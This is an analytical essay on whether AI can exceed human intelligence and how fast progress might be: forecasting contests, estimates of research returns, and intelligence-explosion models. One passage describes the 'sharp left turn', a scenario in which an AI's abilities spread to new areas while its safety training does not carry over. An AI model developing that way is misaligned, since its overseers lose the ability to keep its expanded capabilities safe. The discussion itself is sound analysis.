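The author's example of a limit that no cleverness can remove was that any program for solving SAT problems must take exponential time in the worst case unless P = NP. This claim was too strong even when the author made it, because P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time methods, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. AI has since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so we know that 3-SAT does not need exponential time, although whether P = NP is still unsettled.

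The general argument still holds, since 3-SAT may require a minimum amount of computation that makes large worst cases hopeless. But most experts were wrong about where this limit was, which is a reason not to assume we know where such limits are. Worst cases can also be misleading. As Genewein and colleagues note, approximate methods often do far better in practice than the worst-case limits suggest, and an intelligent system rarely needs a perfect answer to the hardest version of a problem.

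One commenter cited the slow adoption of ReLU as direct evidence that human researchers are far from optimal. ReLU is a simple function, used in many neural networks, that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A paper in *Nature* explained one of its advantages in 2000, but AI researchers ignored it for about a decade, and ReLU became dominant only around 2015. The commenter thought the discovery should have been made in the 1970s. The post's author replied that even an AI at the limit of intelligence would have to skim most of what it read, so it would also miss things that look obvious in hindsight. That is true, but a system that could read more carefully would miss fewer of them. The example therefore suggests a lot of room for improvement, mostly from better use of existing knowledge, as the knowledge-use account predicts.

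Biology gives a stronger reason to doubt that brains are near the limit. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) lists several constraints on brains, including the difficulty of birth, the energy brains use, the slow speed of neural signals, and the larger share of space that bigger brains have to devote to wiring. These constraints have nothing to do with how useful intelligence is, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had stopped brain growth just where more intelligence ceased to help.

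Intelligence seems to keep helping even at the top of the human range. Sotala cites a study that followed exceptionally talented young people in the United States for decades.

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Gained tenure at a top-50 US university | Held a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | not given | 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
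| Top 1 in 10,000 | not given | not given | 19% |

The tenure figures may exaggerate the benefit of greater ability, because universities have a limited number of posts and a slightly better candidate can win the post outright. People compete less directly for patents, and patent rates also keep rising with ability. But the groups may differ in more than ability, and we can't infer from these figures what happens beyond the human range.

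Yudkowsky argues that because the human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, evolution cannot have needed exponentially more hardware for each equal gain in ability. He infers that much of the gain came from better design, and that modest improvements could again have dramatic effects. This assumes that most of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from thinking better, which Henrich would deny.

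Bostrom argues that better minds are possible because human abilities need specialised circuits as well as general processing power. Some people of normal intelligence, for instance, cannot recognise a tune however hard they try. Bostrom suggests there may be other talents that nobody has, because our ancestors never evolved the circuits for them. People would struggle to notice that they lacked such a talent, just as a tone-deaf person who had never heard of music would. This makes qualitatively better minds quite plausible, but we can't tell from it how useful the missing talents would be.

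### Whether people can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be to us what we are to chimpanzees. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers". He compares minds to general-purpose computers, which can all run the same programs given enough time and memory. He thinks that once our ancestors could create explanations of any kind, there was nothing further to add, so people can in principle understand anything that any mind can. An AI might have more speed or memory, but people could use technology to increase their own.

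A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* similarly suggested that language may make a mind "cognitively complete". But the commenter thought that intelligence would still depend on quantities such as speed and memory, and this is the main weakness in using Deutsch's view to argue for a low ceiling. A person who did one step of a calculation every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to do a billion steps. An ordinary computer processor does that many in about a second. Both can do the calculation in principle, but the person would be too slow to use it to steer a rocket.

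Following the steps of someone else's thinking is also different from understanding it. If you worked through a simulation of Einstein's brain with pencil and paper, you might write down the equations of general relativity without knowing what they meant. So a person who could carry out every step that a better mind takes might still not be able to have the same ideas.

Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence requires only that a system do things people cannot do in practice. A system could meet that definition even if Deutsch is right, as he may well be, that no explanation is permanently beyond us. For example, a system would qualify if it found a theory that would take the best physicists 10,000 years to find, even if they could understand it in a month once they saw it.

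### When the world is hard to predict

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues, in a passage that Smith quotes, that AI can far surpass people at chess because human limitations matter so much there, but that few real-world tasks are like this. In many others, it argues, people are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains because the events themselves are partly random. The paper predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

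The arithmetic of forecasting shows why this is plausible. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is q, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster still has an average penalty of 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an average penalty of 0.22, which is less than 5% worse. Near the limit, a large gain in insight makes little difference to the score.

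Chaos also makes events further in the future much harder to predict. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as accurately extends the forecast by less than a week. Lawfare quotes Edward Lorenz, who described the "butterfly effect", as concluding that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent".

But p depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose that, by looking more closely at events that seem 70% likely, the forecaster can separate them into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 50% chance. The lowest possible average penalty then falls from 0.21 to 0.17, because some of the apparent randomness was a pattern that nobody had seen.

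As Sotala explains, research on human expertise suggests that experts seldom compare all the options. A firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and immediately knows what to watch for and what usually works. In an unfamiliar situation, she simulates what would happen, for example by imagining where a rescue harness would pull on someone's body. Both skills rely on mental representations that she has built by trying things and seeing the results.

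Experience improves judgement much less in some fields than in others. The psychologist James Shanteau found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants tend to perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts tend to perform badly. A field where experts perform badly may be too random to learn, or it may have patterns but give people too little feedback to learn them. An intelligence analyst, for example, may never find out whether she was right. Randomness would limit any mind, but better records and more practice can partly fix a lack of feedback.

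Political forecasting seems to have suffered from both. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers, and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was impossible. Tetlock later helped run tournaments with shorter-range questions, and the best participants, called superforecasters, outperformed professional analysts who had access to classified information. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. Long-range political forecasting may still be impossible, but at shorter range the earlier experts were not at the limit of what can be predicted.

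Sotala thinks AI could go further in the same way. According to Klein, human mental simulations are usually limited to about three causes and six steps, while computer models can have thousands of variables. An AI could also investigate several parts of a question at once, and practise on records of past events as chess students do when they guess a grandmaster's next move. But Sotala also describes an economist who predicted Poland's move to a market economy fairly well from three variables. That suggests choosing the right variables matters more than having many, and AI systems are still often bad at picking out what matters.

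### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting is a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim because they made a specific prediction and nobody can look up the answers in advance. The fairest comparison is a series of contests on Metaculus, a forecasting website, in which a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the bots lost.

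| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the latest results, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals' lead over the bots was so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places on the combined leaderboard, down from nine in the spring.

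Another test, ForecastBench, mixes questions from prediction markets with questions that a program generates from databases. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the market questions, which often require judgement about unusual events, a system from Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

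This comparison is weaker because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed record of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute admits that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that organisers test many AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the human score by luck. Neither objection applies to the Metaculus series, which also ended in a near tie.

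Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore still stands, since AI has caught up with teams of the best human forecasters but has not meaningfully outperformed them. This supports their argument much less than it would have in mid-2025, when the bots were losing badly. AI would match humans at some point whether it was about to stop there or go on to surpass them. The bots' progress slowed as the gap approached zero, which might be a sign of a ceiling. But the earlier gain came over about a year and the later one over a single season, and the later change was too small to distinguish from chance.

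There is also evidence that people are below the limit on some kinds of questions. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He lists several failures, including a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. An event with a 5% chance sometimes happens, so one such miss proves little. But irreducible error should push results above and below expectations about equally often. Forecasters who keep erring in the same direction can in principle do better.

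AI systems also have weaknesses that the main contests do not test. About a year before Alexander wrote, they did much worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts he consulted thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters. Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts because they want to know what would happen if they chose differently.

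AI did not necessarily reach human level at forecasting by reasoning better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says he thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's. But he says a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. If he is right, AI reached human level mainly through speed and better use of available information, as one would expect on the knowledge-use account.

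### How much better forecasts could be

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He was replying to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office revenue. If markets full of clever people improve so little on simple models, there may be little room for AI to improve on them further.

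Astral Codex Ten gives a good explanation of why sports results are hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people don't want to watch a contest with a predictable result, whereas geopolitics has no such rules. Compared with forecasting 50% on every question, the professionals on Metaculus score 0.13 Brier points better, while the sports markets in Reeves's study scored only 0.04 better.

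Alexander then estimated in three ways how well the best possible forecaster would score, on a scale where an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improved on the best people as much as markets improved on simple models, it would score 56. If it improved on them as much as Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful forecasting team, improved on ordinary superforecasters, it would score 65. A comparison with chess gave 85. He admits that these estimates are rough, and AI's gain may not resemble any of the past ones.

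He also worked out what the scores would mean in practice. Suppose a prediction market gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen. The three imagined systems would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. These gains are more valuable than the averages suggest. If a forecaster gives 64% to half of such questions and 36% to the other half, and her percentages are accurate, her average forecast for the events that happen will be only about 54%. Yet she will be on the right side of 50% nearly two-thirds of the time, on questions where the market is no better than a coin toss. With an average of 62%, she would be on the right side about three-quarters of the time.

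So even a fairly low ceiling could leave room for large advantages in investment or war, where someone makes many decisions against opponents with less insight. It would rule out a mind that can foresee history in detail, which the more godlike pictures of superintelligence seem to require. But a system could also become very powerful by reacting well to events it did not foresee.

### Patterns too diffuse for people

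Smith takes a position between the two accounts. In his July 2026 post on Noahpinion, he allows that individual reasoning may be close to its limit, but thinks AI could still make discoveries that no group of people could. Some parts of the world may follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain but not chaotic. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules that would let computers use it, with little success, and then language models learned to use it well without anyone being able to say how. Smith suggests that economies, plasmas and turbulent air might also follow cloud laws.

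Simple arithmetic shows how such a law could stay hidden. Suppose 1,001 clues each point to the right answer 52% of the time, and their errors are independent. A person who can consider three clues at once and goes with the majority will be right 53% of the time, barely more often than with one clue. A system that can do the same with all 1,001 will be right about 90% of the time. No single clue matters much, so there is no short explanation for anyone to find or teach.

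Sotala reports that computer models can judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends can. In one such model, men who liked a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual, a connection no psychologist would have proposed as a theory.

Smith thinks cloud laws, which are patterns made up of very many faint clues, would prove Chollet wrong about tools. People working together have to put what they notice into words, and a pattern like this is lost when they try. Cloud laws would also be a problem for Deutsch, whose claim is about explanations. If a regularity has no explanation simpler than the full list of clues, being able to understand every explanation doesn't help much.

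But nobody knows how common cloud laws are. Language may be a misleading example, because people produce it and every child learns it, so we already knew that a brain could handle its patterns. Turbulence and economies might turn out to be mostly chaotic. Forecasting contests will help to show whether political events follow cloud laws. If they do, AI should soon forecast them much better than professional forecasters can. If what the professionals can't predict is mostly chance, AI should stay roughly level with them.

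Smith says that this kind of discovery would not depend on how smart AI is compared with a single person. That is not quite right under the earlier definition of raw intelligence, which holds knowledge, speed and number of copies fixed. Suppose a person and an AI system study the same records for the same time, and only the system finds the pattern, because it can consider more of the records at once. The system has solved a new problem that the person could not, so it has more raw intelligence. Psychologists associate a larger working memory with faster learning, and we usually consider people who can keep more in mind more intelligent, not just better equipped.

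Having a lot of storage also doesn't automatically give a computer a large working memory. Sotala points out that adding memory chips to a computer simulating a human brain would not let the simulated person keep more in mind. Differences in working memory may depend on how well people separate relevant from irrelevant information, which is much closer to reasoning than to storage.

Some AI systems are still better described as tools. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins using patterns that no biologist could write down, but it cannot do anything else. Biologists can use its predictions even though they can't find the patterns themselves. If AI's advantage came only from programs like this, a human team with the same programs would have most of it too. But if the advantage depended on noticing a faint pattern in the middle of a chain of reasoning, combining it with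 others and deciding what to investigate next, it would come from the AI's own intelligence, because people could not do that by reading a program's output.

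## How fast progress would be on each account

If AI can get far beyond human intelligence, it might take a year or a century to do so. People who expect an intelligence explosion think progress could be fast because each improvement in AI would speed up the next. If superintelligence comes from better use of human knowledge, progress could also be fast at first, while AI catches up with everything people have worked out, but it is less clear what would keep it fast afterwards.

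### How AI could speed up its own progress

Most models of an intelligence explosion estimate how fast software could improve if hardware stayed fixed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the idea with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose a company's hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. But the easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling might need six papers, which would take two researchers three months. If the third doubling needs 18 papers, it will take four researchers four and a half months. AI keeps improving in this example, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

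If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125, and so on. However many there are, they take less than eight months in total, so in the model AI becomes infinitely efficient by then. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but it means progress would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

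The returns to research, r, determine which of these happens. They are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so efficiency is proportional to E^r, where E is all the research done so far. To double efficiency, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes

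2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is above 1 the doublings get faster, and if it is below 1 they get slower.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.7 months |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain. Even when r is 0.7, progress starts fast, with five doublings in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson roughly estimated in 2025 that the capacity of the best AI systems was doubling about five times a year from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined.

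### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson report estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve SAT problems. They put r for AI as a whole at around 1 to 4, because these figures leave out most new capabilities. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware is fixed, since researchers would no longer get more computing power for experiments every year.

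A newer analysis, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

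Ho and Whitfill explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* why they trust their numbers less than this might suggest. They measured research on language models by counting papers about language, which misses some important ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision work that today's language models owe much of their residual connections to. They also tried using OpenAI's staff and computing power as the measure of research, which gives an r just under 1.

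A larger problem is that research needs experiments as well as researchers. Ho and Whitfill think computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at a leading laboratory. If only the other third can grow, they argue, every estimate of r should be divided by three, which puts all of them below 1. Their argument depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds in its baseline estimate that extra thinking can do this quite well. But according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow with the largest models.

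It is also unclear what r has been measuring. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, some past gains came from making better use of human writing, much as the knowledge-use account would predict. Developers might not be able to repeat those gains once they have extracted most of the useful knowledge in human writing.

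### More AI researchers and better ones

Another weakness of the usual model, which matters a lot for comparing the two accounts, is that it treats a large enough number of poor researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

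Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on a given amount of hardware, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, people have to do the rest. Even unlimited AI labour could then raise total research input to only

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could manage alone. Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about six times. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times.

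An explosion requires capability to rise fast enough to keep raising this limit, and efficiency to rise fast enough to supply the AI labour to reach it. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happened in 49% of his simulations, which allowed for this uncertainty. It happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

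This is the best estimate so far, and it is close to even odds. AI could also cause such an explosion without reasoning much better than we do. It would need to learn the research tasks that people can already do, then do more of them at lower cost. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says that similar models describe an efficiency explosion, or "labour explosion", and that we still lack a model of growing intelligence itself. An r above 1 is therefore compatible with the knowledge-use account. It would support the raw-intelligence account only if the extra researchers then worked out how to build a better reasoner, as Bostrom's point about indirect reach suggests they eventually could.

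### Whether growth could run away

The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case against an explosion in his 2024 article *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He thinks predictions of long-lasting acceleration need unusually strong evidence, and he sees good reasons to expect the opposite. Ideas usually get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and hardware will run into physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in performance at tasks such as chess. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption, and expect most real processes to follow an S-shaped curve that levels off.

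The model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, which lowers r. Thorstad's best point is that r can change. It has to fall to zero eventually, when there is nothing left to improve, and we have no good way to tell how soon it would drop below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who forecast a century's progress in a decade, think there is still a lot of room for improvement. They cite a rough estimate that language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood.

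The chess example is weaker than it looks. Ord uses chess ratings to show that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and steady on another. Ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade therefore improves steadily in rating but exponentially in odds. However, switching from a quantity to its logarithm does not change whether growth becomes infinite.

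Ord then shows that infinite growth is harder to reach than it is in the usual equations, where every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In reality, a new AI system must be finished before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls the time it takes to build each new system the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into a year, so growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however much better each generation is.

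As a rough example, if r = 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month, progress in the simple model becomes infinite after about nine months. If instead each generation takes three months to build and its improvements arrive all at once, software is about 150 times as efficient after nine months, or three generations. Each generation still brings a bigger improvement than the last, so progress accelerates, but it never becomes infinite.

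Infinite growth in a finite time requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers that double the speed of computers and so double their own speed. If their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and an endless series of them fits into four years. But if the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit, so an endless series never fits into a finite time. A thousand generations take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.

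Ord thinks generation times will probably hit a minimum. Progress might then speed up from its human pace to a much faster machine pace, continue exponentially at that pace for a while, and level off. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a related reason for delay. Some research has to wait for earlier results, which limits how much researchers can do at once.

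*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) offers an argument on the other side. Its model includes the rest of the economy, so better software helps other kinds of research and a richer economy pays for more research. In the simulations, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. That figure comes from a continuous model, so Ord's objection presumably applies to it. But Ord also points out that making AI research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous even without an explosion.

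### Better use of knowledge as a one-off gain

We can add the knowledge-use account to the same model. Suppose the first doubling would normally take 12 months, but AI becomes eight times as efficient without any research time by making better use of what people already know. That is three doublings, so AI skips the first three. At r = 1.2 these would have taken 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months, so the gain saves about 32 months. At r = 0.7 they would have taken 12, 16.2 and 21.7 months, so it saves about 50 months.

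The gain does not change r, and the next doubling still takes 8.5 months in the first case and 29 months in the second. Progress still accelerates or slows down as it would have without the gain.

This assumes that the free gain uses up improvements that the research would otherwise have found, which may not be true. Wide reading could make AI researchers eight times as productive and leave all the software improvements still to be made. Every later doubling would then take an eighth of the time. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), point out that most new technologies are at best a one-off multiplier of this sort, which is why they don't set off self-sustaining progress.

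| Time for a thousandfold gain if the first doubling would take a year | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No help from better use of knowledge | 53 years | 6.3 years |
| An eightfold gain that replaces the first three doublings | 49 years | 3.6 years |
| Researchers who are eight times as productive | 6.7 years | 9 months |

At r = 0.7, the more productive researchers take 6.7 years to reach a thousandfold improvement, only slightly longer than researchers with no help take at r = 1.2. Over that range, a large one-off gain in productivity can matter about as much as whether there is an explosion. Much later, the difference in r would matter far more, because doublings at r = 0.7 keep getting slower.

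Better use of knowledge could also raise r itself. In the standard model, r equals λ/β, where λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1. Sharing results perfectly would prevent duplication and raise λ to 1, its highest possible value, which would raise r to 1 but no higher. To get an explosion, AI would also have to lower β, which might happen if every discovery gave it new ideas to combine with the old ones.

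Alternatively, AI might get better at using knowledge each time its software improved, which would make the gain part of the feedback loop rather than a one-off. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If each doubling also made AI researchers 35% more productive, because they got more out of what they had read, the two effects would cancel out and progress would stop slowing down. A larger gain would make progress accelerate.

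Better use of knowledge could also slow research down. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, present a growth model in which AI condenses existing knowledge and people combine the results into new ideas. Condensing saves effort, but it may remove details that later prove valuable. In the model, AI speeds up discovery when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but faster AI progress can reduce innovation when the amount of knowledge is between those extremes. This risk may be smaller if AI also does the combining, since it could go back to the original material.

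### Whether AI could repeat the leap that culture gave humans

People who expect AI to take off abruptly often cite the fact that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of the time it took apes to evolve. If Henrich is right that this was mainly due to cumulative culture, the question is whether AI has a similar leap ahead of it.

Humans went from having no cumulative culture to having some, and Barnett thinks AI can't repeat that step because developers train it on the products of human culture from the start. On this view, AI should improve without any sudden break as it gets better at using those products.

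This has held up fairly well. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do the software and research tasks that AI completes half the time. According to Tadepalli, this length has doubled every four to seven months. That is extremely fast growth, by a factor of three to eight a year, but it is a trend rather than a single leap. However, AI may still have a zero-to-one step of its own to come if copies begin to share experience directly. Copies of today's systems share little of what they learn after release, and no human society has ever been able to pass experience directly from one mind to all the others.

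Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2023. He was arguing against the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's name for a scenario in which AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the training that kept it safe does not carry over. Pope thinks human progress sped up sharply because culture removed an unusual bottleneck. Before culture, people learned an enormous amount during their lives, but evolution could pass on only genes, so nearly all of that learning was lost when they died. AI training never had this bottleneck, because developers can train each new model on everything the last one learned from.

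Pope allowed that progress could be rapid if AI took over AI research or produced its own training data. Models now learn mathematics and programming largely from their own attempts, and they do a growing share of AI research. So his argument gives good reason not to infer a sudden leap from human history, but much less reason to expect slow AI progress.

Liimatainen expects AI to learn quickly and then slow down. People have shaped their culture over many generations to be easy to learn, pass on and recombine. If machines learn even somewhat as we do, these qualities should help them too. AI should then soon reach the limits of human knowledge and make whatever easy discoveries lie just beyond. Progress should be harder after that, because nobody has already put the material into a form that is easy to learn.

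Lukas Gloor, who has written about AI risk, expects nearly the reverse. He separates what a system has learned from its potential to learn, and thinks small differences in potential can lead to very different results. A 19-year-old may get much more out of the same library than a 12-year-old. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on text about human biases but did not start looking for biases in its own reasoning, and it could not tell a good book on evolution from a bad one. Gloor suggests that past some threshold of judgement, AI would suddenly be able to pick out the best ideas in all its training data, and would then use the whole culture overhang at once.

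The 2026 results in mathematics fit Gloor's account better than Liimatainen's, because models went well past the easy discoveries near the edge of what people knew. Progress in mathematics has so far not slowed at the human frontier.

But this may have more to do with how easy proofs are to check than with judgement. Outside mathematics, models still struggle to pick out important findings, and in forecasting they have only matched the best professionals. Liimatainen would expect this, though models have matched the professionals for too short a time to show a lasting slowdown. Perhaps AI crosses Gloor's threshold separately in each field, and much sooner where it can check its answers.

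### Whether developers will miss something simple

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, gave a different reason not to rely on the human example, which Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being good at science or at building on one another's knowledge. A few simple changes might have made them far better at both, but there was little selection pressure for those changes until the abilities began to matter for survival. So human ability could leap ahead when they did. AI developers, by contrast, are always looking for ways to make AI more useful, so Christiano expects its usefulness to rise more smoothly.

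Ngo doubted both halves of this. He thought there was only a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Culture may be of little use to an animal until it has a good memory and good social skills, as the research on copying accuracy suggests. In that case, the leap can't be explained by something evolution had missed, and even developers who aimed directly at useful AI might see a similar leap.

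He gave only a 30% chance that developers would keep finding every simple but powerful improvement. AI researchers had neglected neural networks for years after an influential book pointed out their limitations. Developers also leave most of a modern network's design to an automatic training process they do not understand well, which makes it easier to miss something important. If a good idea has more effect with more computing power, finding it late will cause a bigger jump.

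One reply to Ngo was that developers will notice partial progress towards any useful ability as long as they keep judging AI by how useful it is, so they do not need to be better at searching than evolution was. Ngo pointed out another reason AI's usefulness might rise smoothly. People can do the parts of a job that AI cannot yet do, so even a system with uneven abilities can be useful, while an animal has to manage everything itself.

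The evidence since then is mixed. Developers had known about reinforcement learning for decades before they used it to teach language models to reason, and DeepSeek's result showed how much one such change could do. Ngo had this sort of overlooked improvement in mind. But METR's broader trend contains no comparable jump, which supports Christiano's view. The dispute has little to do with speed, since, as Ngo says, Christiano's "continuous" takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view.

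### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and that this doesn't require an intelligence explosion. They start from the amount of thinking that people put into research, which grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025 they estimated that the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year and that AI was becoming about ten times as efficient to run each year, so the amount of work AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year.

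Once AI does as much research as people, its growth would largely determine how fast total research effort grows. By their calculation, that effort would have to grow 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress in a decade. In their cautious scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing and there is no software feedback loop, but AI's research effort still grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They allow that physical experiments and equipment would hold research back, and raise their estimate of the growth needed to 10,000-fold. Growth in the cautious scenario is still about a thousand times that.

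The calculation depends on the assumption that more AI work means more progress. If AI can mostly add more competent work on ideas that people already have, the last thousandfold increase might achieve very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, so their century of progress would bring decades' worth of advances in some fields and few advances in others.

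Their cautious case assumes only that AI matches human researchers and keeps getting cheaper, so it fits the knowledge-use account well. They think it underestimates progress, because developers could also use the gains to make each AI researcher better. In some fields, the most productive human researchers achieve hundreds of times as much as their colleagues, with brains of about the same size. If AI could surpass the best of them, progress would have a second source of speed, from which the raw-intelligence account predicts the most dramatic results.

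### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that the share was 1% in March. The odds therefore rose from about 1:99 to about 1:3, roughly doubling every month. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and models tend to rate their own work more highly.

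An intelligence explosion needs AI to take over research, so a rise this fast makes one more likely. But at 26%, the effect on the speed of progress could still be modest. If we treat 26% as the share of tasks AI can do in Tadepalli's formula, even unlimited AI labour would raise research input only 2.2-fold. Most of the acceleration would come later, as AI took over the remaining tasks.

The figure also fits the knowledge-use account slightly better than the other account. Claude only had to reason well enough to do a quarter of the Anthropic researchers' work cheaply in order to lead it, and it could do that without reasoning better than they do. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

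The other important measurement is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published its record of this loss in November, using its own code as the text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would have suggested a slowdown.

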